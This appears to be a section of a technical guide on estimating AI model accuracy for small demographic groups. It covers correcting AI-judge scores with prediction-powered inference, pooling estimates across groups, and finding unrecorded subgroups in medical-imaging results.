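Evaluators can also sample by outcome. Sutariya and Petersen built their X-ray test set by drawing up to 35 positive cases of each of 11 labels from each of five racial groups. This provides enough ill patients in every group, but it changes how common illness is in the test set, so accuracy on the test set does not directly estimate accuracy in a real hospital.

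Some developers pick questions that seem informative and use older models' results to predict the new model's full score. Kawano and colleagues cite research in which no such method consistently beat a random subset once the new model was more accurate than the older ones.

### Checking only some groups

The developer could split all 400 grades evenly between groups A and D. D's standard error would fall to 2.8 points, but the developer would not notice a change that harmed B or C. This risk is greater when teams choose groups for convenience or publicity, as some teams in Madaio and colleagues' study did.

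The choice of attribute matters too. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, the heart model was right for 88% of images of men and 87% of images of women, but its accuracy was 80% for patients with fluid in the lungs. An evaluator who compared only men and women would have missed this problem.

Grading a few answers from each remaining group reduces the danger. If people grade 20 answers for a group and only 10 are right, the Wilson interval for the group's accuracy runs from 0.30 to 0.70. That interval is too wide to report, but it is enough to show that something is badly wrong.

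### Correcting an AI judge

An AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, costs little to run. Kawano and colleagues paid about six dollars to have a small one, gpt-5-nano, predict how users had rated 68,371 chatbot answers. People spending two minutes on each answer would have needed about 2,300 hours.

The developer can't simply treat the judge's scores as grades. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that doing so gives invalid intervals except under unrealistic assumptions, such as a perfect prediction model. Comparisons between groups are especially at risk because results can be biased when a judge is more reliable on some parts of the test set than on others, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

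Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that uses the cheap predictions and corrects them. For each group, it works like this:

1. The judge scores every answer.
2. People grade a random sample of the same answers.
3. The developer subtracts the judge's score from the human grade for each answer in the sample, and averages the differences.
4. The developer adds that average to the judge's average score over all the answers.

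If *f* is the judge's score and *y* the human grade, the estimate is

(average of f over all N answers) + (average of y − f over the n graded answers)

Suppose the judge passes 88% of D's 500 answers. People grade a random 50 and pass 40 of them, or 80%. The judge passed 46 of the same 50, or 92%, so its pass rate on the sample is 12 points too high. Subtracting 12 points from 88% gives a corrected estimate of 76%. This is lower than the human result of 80% because the judge passed 92% of the sample but only 88% of all 500 answers, which suggests that the sampled answers were better than the rest.

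The estimate is right on average however poor the judge is. A better judge makes it more precise, because the differences between *y* and *f* vary less. In this example, the judge passed seven answers that the people failed and failed one that the people passed. They agree 84% of the time, but the standard error is only about 5% smaller than with the human grades alone.

A later version adds a setting, λ, for how far to trust the judge:

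(average of y in the sample) + λ × (average of f over all answers − average of f in the sample)

With λ = 0 the developer ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 the result is the same as before. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed λ keeps the estimate unbiased, and that a good choice of λ guarantees the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human grades alone. The best λ is the covariance of *y* and *f* divided by the variance of *f*. Here it is 0.60, which gives an estimate of 0.776 and a standard error about 9% smaller than without the judge. Grading nine or ten more answers would have reduced the standard error by the same amount.

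### How much a judge can save

With the best λ, the number of human grades needed for a given precision is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human grades. A correlation of 0.7 cuts the number by about half, and 0.9 cuts it by about four fifths. In the example, ρ is 0.41. Kawano and colleagues' judge had a correlation of 0.40 with users' ratings, and using it this way only reduced the typical error in a group's average from 2.51 to 2.42 points on a 100-point scale.

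*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge is no better than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. In the paper's experiments, the reduction was smaller still. This limit matters most to companies building the strongest models, because they have no better model to use as a judge, while a developer tuning a small model can use a much stronger one.

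Each group also needs its own correction. Suppose the judge overstates the model's score by 2 points for group A and 12 for group D. If most of the answers come from A, a single correction for all groups would be close to 2 points and leave D's score nearly 10 points too high. The judge's error can also differ between models, so a developer should not reuse one candidate's correction for the next. The new model may make mistakes that the judge is worse at detecting, and picking the candidate with the highest score would favour such models.

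Poor predictors can make the estimates worse if the developer leaves λ at 1. Kawano and colleagues tested this with 9,324 benchmark questions, divided into 34 types of task. They estimated the accuracy of phi-4, a Microsoft language model, on each type from a random 10% of the questions, about 27 per type, and repeated the sampling 100 times. They already knew whether phi-4 had answered each question correctly, so they could measure the error in each estimate exactly.

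The typical error was 8.2 percentage points with the sampled answers alone. Predicting phi-4's results from those of an older mathematics model raised the error to 10.6 points, as the two models' results had a correlation of only 0.31. Tuning λ reduced it to 8.0. A better predictor was the share of older models that had answered each question correctly, which had a correlation of 0.61 with phi-4's results and reduced the error to 7.4 points. A developer tuning a model may have a similar record, because earlier candidates have often answered the same questions.

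*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) shows how to share some information between groups while keeping the separate corrections. The study examined whether chatbots gave different answers to election questions when users stated their race or party. It made 72 comparisons, each with 186 pairs of answers. People judged how similar the answers were in 40 pairs per comparison, with five people judging each pair, for a total of 14,400 judgements.

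To analyse one comparison, they used the human judgements from the other 71 to learn how an AI judge's scores translate into human ones. They then corrected the translated scores using the 40 pairs from the comparison itself. This narrowed the intervals. They also prove that when λ is tuned, the translation helps only if it is nonlinear, for example if the judge is accurate about very similar answers but too harsh on the rest. Tuning λ already corrects for a judge that is uniformly harsh.

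In tests where a stronger AI model stood in for the human judges, tuning λ on a few dozen labels or fewer made the intervals too narrow, so they contained the true value less often than they should. Fixing λ at 1 helped. For a group as small as D, the developer therefore has to choose between tuning λ, which protects against a poor judge, and fixing it at 1, which gives a more reliable interval.

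These methods work only if the graded answers are a random sample. In Kawano and colleagues' earlier experiment, the sample contained too many rejected answers. Adding more labels did not remove the resulting error, and prediction-powered inference would not have removed it either. Users gave the answers they preferred an average of 82 out of 100 and the others 54, but the judge's scores for the two kinds differed by only about 5 points, so they could not reveal most of the sample's bias. A company that mainly reviews complaints can use them to find problems, but it needs a separate random sample to estimate how common those problems are.

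### Pooling across groups

So far, each group's estimate has relied mainly on its own labels. Pooling also uses the other groups' results. In 1979 the statisticians Fay and Herriot used it to estimate incomes in small places from census data. Their model pulls each group's result towards a shared prediction, and pulls harder when the result is less precise:

pooled estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × shared prediction

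w = s / (s + d)

Here *s* is the variance between the groups' true results and *d* is the group's squared standard error. In the running example, *s* is 0.0018, the corrected variance from the section on summary metrics. The simplest shared prediction is the average of the groups, 0.875. For group D, *d* is 0.0032, so the weight on its own result is 0.0018 / 0.0050, or 0.36. The combined estimate is 0.36 × 0.80 + 0.64 × 0.875, or about 0.85.

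| Group | Own result | *d* | Weight on own result | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.00006 | 0.97 | 0.919 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.00018 | 0.91 | 0.898 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.00042 | 0.81 | 0.879 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.0032 | 0.36 | 0.848 |

Only D changes much. With 200 people instead of 50, D's weight would rise to 0.69 and its estimate would be 0.82.

Pooling adds some statistical bias but reduces chance error. If the groups vary as the model assumes, the typical error for a group of D's size falls from 5.7 points to 3.4. But four groups are too few to estimate *s* well, and D's estimate would be 0.865 if *s* were 0.0005 and 0.829 if *s* were 0.005. The method is better suited to dozens of groups.

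The weight also depends on *d*, which is unreliable in small groups. If people grade ten answers for a group and all ten are right, the usual formula makes *d* zero, so the method would give full weight to one of its least reliable results. Herlihy and colleagues avoid this by estimating a single per-person variance across all groups and dividing it by each group's size.

### The risk of hiding a real problem

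D's result may be low because the model is worse for D or because of bad luck, and the pooled estimate cannot show which is the case. If D's true accuracy is 0.80, the pooled estimate will be too high about 99% of the time, by nearly 5 points on average. Its typical error will be 5.2 points, only slightly below the 5.7 without pooling. A developer who required an accuracy of at least 0.83 for every group would hold back the model based on D's own result but release it based on the pooled estimate.

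The objection is serious because disaggregated evaluation is meant to find groups like D. The method is most accurate for groups that resemble the others and least accurate for a small group that the model serves unusually badly. Herlihy and colleagues found the same effect in real data when they applied a related method to the speech recognition results from Koenecke's team. It moved the estimates for Black men, who had the highest error rates, and white women, who had the lowest, towards the average.

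Reporting an interval helps, but only to a degree. The model gives D a standard error of √(0.0018 × 0.0032 / 0.0050), or 3.4 points, and an interval from 0.78 to 0.91. The interval includes 0.80, so a careful reader would not conclude that D is fine. But these intervals have their stated coverage only on average across groups, and coverage for a single group can be lower. If D's true accuracy is 0.80 and nothing else changes, its interval would contain that value only about 82% of the time. This is part of why Emmenegger and colleagues avoid pooling the estimates themselves. A developer who pools should print D's own result and interval next to the pooled ones.

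### Better predictions for each group

A stronger response is to stop pulling every group's estimate towards the same average. If other evidence suggests that the model gets about 82% right for D, the shared prediction for D can be set to 0.82, which makes the pooled estimate 0.81. Kawano and colleagues tested how much this helps in their benchmark study by adding one component at a time. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

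| Method | Predictor: older mathematics model | Predictor: small general model | Predictor: share of older models correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the sampled answers | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Pooled towards one average | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Pooled towards a prediction for each task type | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| The same, using tuned prediction-powered estimates | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same, pooling related task types more closely | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

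Pooling towards a single average barely helped, and most of the improvement came from the predictions. The best combination was nearly as accurate as simple averages from twice as many labels, which had an error of 5.6 points.

The two weaker predictors were about equally accurate on single answers, but the small general model predicted much better which types of task phi-4 did poorly on. The mathematics model did well on mathematics and badly on following instructions, a pattern phi-4 did not share. An AI judge could mislead in the same way if it graded one group too leniently. A developer choosing a judge should therefore check how well it predicts differences between groups as well as individual grades.

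Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression estimates each group's result from the attributes that define the group. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 is a base level plus effects for being Hispanic, being a woman and being over 80, plus an adjustment for that combination. The test set had only 6 such patients, but data from everyone else over 80 helped to estimate the effect of age. The method can also use other facts about a group, such as how often its members had been in hospital the year before.

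It chooses the effects, θ, that minimise

Σ (estimate for group a − own result for group a)² / σₐ² + λ Σ|θ|

where σₐ² is the group's squared standard error. This λ is a different setting from the one for the judge. It penalises large effects. If it is zero, every group keeps its own result, and if it is very large, all groups get the same average. The developer sets it by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on part of the data and testing it on the rest.

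Herlihy and colleagues tested structured regression on records of diabetes patients from 130 American hospitals. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, so they knew the true results, and drew test sets of 5,000 from it. Age, race and sex defined 32 groups, eight of which had fewer than ten people. Across six metrics, structured regression was much more accurate than calculating each group's results separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its 95% intervals were up to 20% narrower and contained the true result about as often as they should.

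Two simpler pooling methods, James-Stein and empirical Bayes, were about as accurate as structured regression. Herlihy and colleagues prefer structured regression mainly because it can use more information and has established ways to calculate intervals. Even with structured regression, the intervals for false negative rates were still too wide to show whether the groups differed.

The same regression can test whether an intersectional group fares worse than the separate effects of its attributes would predict. In the speech data, the researchers found an additional effect of combining race and gender when they treated all 4,282 recordings as independent. After averaging the recordings for each of the 105 speakers, they still found clear effects of race and of gender, but no reliable evidence of an additional effect from the combination.

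### Checking the pooled estimates

A developer needs a way to tell whether pooling has helped, without knowing the true results. Kawano and colleagues split each group's labels into five parts, fit a method on four, and compare its estimates with simple averages from the fifth. Chance errors in those averages make every method look worse than it is, so the researchers subtract an estimate of that effect.

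They tested the procedure on the chatbot ratings, with 63 groups formed from 21 language models and three types of conversation. A 10% sample gave about 108 ratings per group. The table shows each method's score in one sample and its true error over 100 samples. A developer could calculate only the score.

| Method | Score from one sample | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the sampled ratings | 2.90 | 2.51 |
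| Tuned prediction-powered, with judge | 2.75 | 2.42 |
| Tuned prediction-powered, with judge and other data | 2.39 | 2.15 |
| Pooled, with judge | 2.43 | 2.25 |
| Pooled, with judge and other data | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| Pooled by language model, with judge | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| Pooled by language model, with judge and other data | 1.72 | 1.72 |

The scores ranked all seven methods correctly. In this sample, the winning method's score made it look more accurate than it was, but over 100 samples the reported error of the chosen method averaged 1.07 times the true error. Without the correction for chance, the reported error was four times the true error. The winning method was also more accurate than simple averages from twice as many ratings, which had an error of 1.68.

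The "other data" included whether the user had preferred that answer to the alternatives, which is a strong clue to the rating. A developer testing an unreleased model may have no data this informative, and would then get results closer to those from the judge alone.

The scores also weight each group by its share of the answers, so a method could score best while badly misjudging a group like D, which would count for 2.5% of the total. A developer worried about small groups should weight all groups equally, as Kawano and colleagues did in the benchmark study, and compare the pooled and separate results for the smallest groups. If those results lead to different decisions about a group, the developer should get more labels for it before release.

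### Software for reports with many small groups

*meval*, a toolbox by Sutariya and Petersen, saves work once the labels exist, but it does not reduce labelling or pool groups. The user supplies a table of predictions, correct answers and attributes, and one command produces a report on the groups and their combinations, with intervals chosen to suit small samples.

Comparing every pair of groups would require a huge number of tests, so the toolbox tests each group once, against people who differ from it in every attribute. For example, it compares women under 25 with people who are not women and are 25 or older, which leaves out young men and older women. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the toolbox repeatedly shuffles people between the two groups and recalculates the gap. It then corrects for the number of tests with a slightly less strict version of the Bonferroni method.

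*meval* charts the groups that rank highest on a combination of the size of the gap and the strength of the evidence. This makes a long report quicker to read, but a group like D can rank low just because it is small. The report also leaves out any group below a minimum size set by the user.

### Groups that nobody recorded

All these methods need group labels, which are often missing. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* cites a review that found patients' race or ethnicity reported for fewer than 4% of AI medical devices approved in the United States. When there are no labels, or the recorded groups do not explain the model's failures, software can search the data for groups.

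In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) grouped medical images without using group labels. They used CLIP, a general image model, to turn each image into a list of numbers that represents its content. They then shortened the lists, added the predictions of the model under test, and sorted the images into 15 clusters with similar values. The clustering doesn't require correct diagnoses either, but measuring accuracy within each cluster does.

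On chest X-rays, the researchers repeatedly found clusters with an accuracy below 60%, while most were around 90%. No group based on recorded attributes had an accuracy that low. In a set of skin photographs, one cluster of 738 images had an accuracy of 5%. Only 17 of those images were malignant, so nearly all the mistakes must have been false alarms.

In the October 2026 study, a closer analysis of the X-rays that Bissoto also led, the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected ranged from 10% to 98% across the clusters, compared with 39% to 60% across the recorded groups. Part of that difference arises because the clustering uses the model's predictions, so it can put images that the model marked as positive into one cluster. In the cluster with the 98% detection rate, the model also wrongly flagged 98% of the healthy hearts. Any group selected by the model's positive predictions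 would show the same pattern, regardless of which patients were in it.

The cluster with the 10% figure is more worrying because the model missed nearly all of the enlarged hearts in it. Men and people with a high body mass index were overrepresented in this cluster, and the researchers suggest sending such patients to a doctor instead of relying on the model. But these traits are only more common in the cluster, so a doctor cannot tell from a patient's sex and weight whether that patient belongs to it. Software can assign a new image to the cluster.

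Several clusters had no clear description. Two clusters had similar profiles in the records, and both contained many patients with tubes or other devices, but the model caught 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. Replacing CLIP with an image model trained on medical data produced gaps of a similar size but different clusters, some linked to lung disease. The clusters may also change with each candidate model, because they depend on its predictions. To compare candidates, a developer would have to use the same clusters for all of them.

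Some evidence suggests that clusters can help developers fix a model. One cluster contained many patients with pacemakers, and retraining the model to do better on that cluster raised its balanced accuracy on images with pacemaker labels from 70.0% to 73.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on ill patients and its accuracy on healthy ones. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain could be partly due to chance.

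In both studies, the X-ray clusters matched patients' sex, age and ethnicity poorly. They more closely reflected how the image was taken, such as from the front or the side. The clusters therefore cannot replace results for recorded groups. The model detected 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients and 43% in white patients, and the researchers could measure this difference only because the dataset recorded race.
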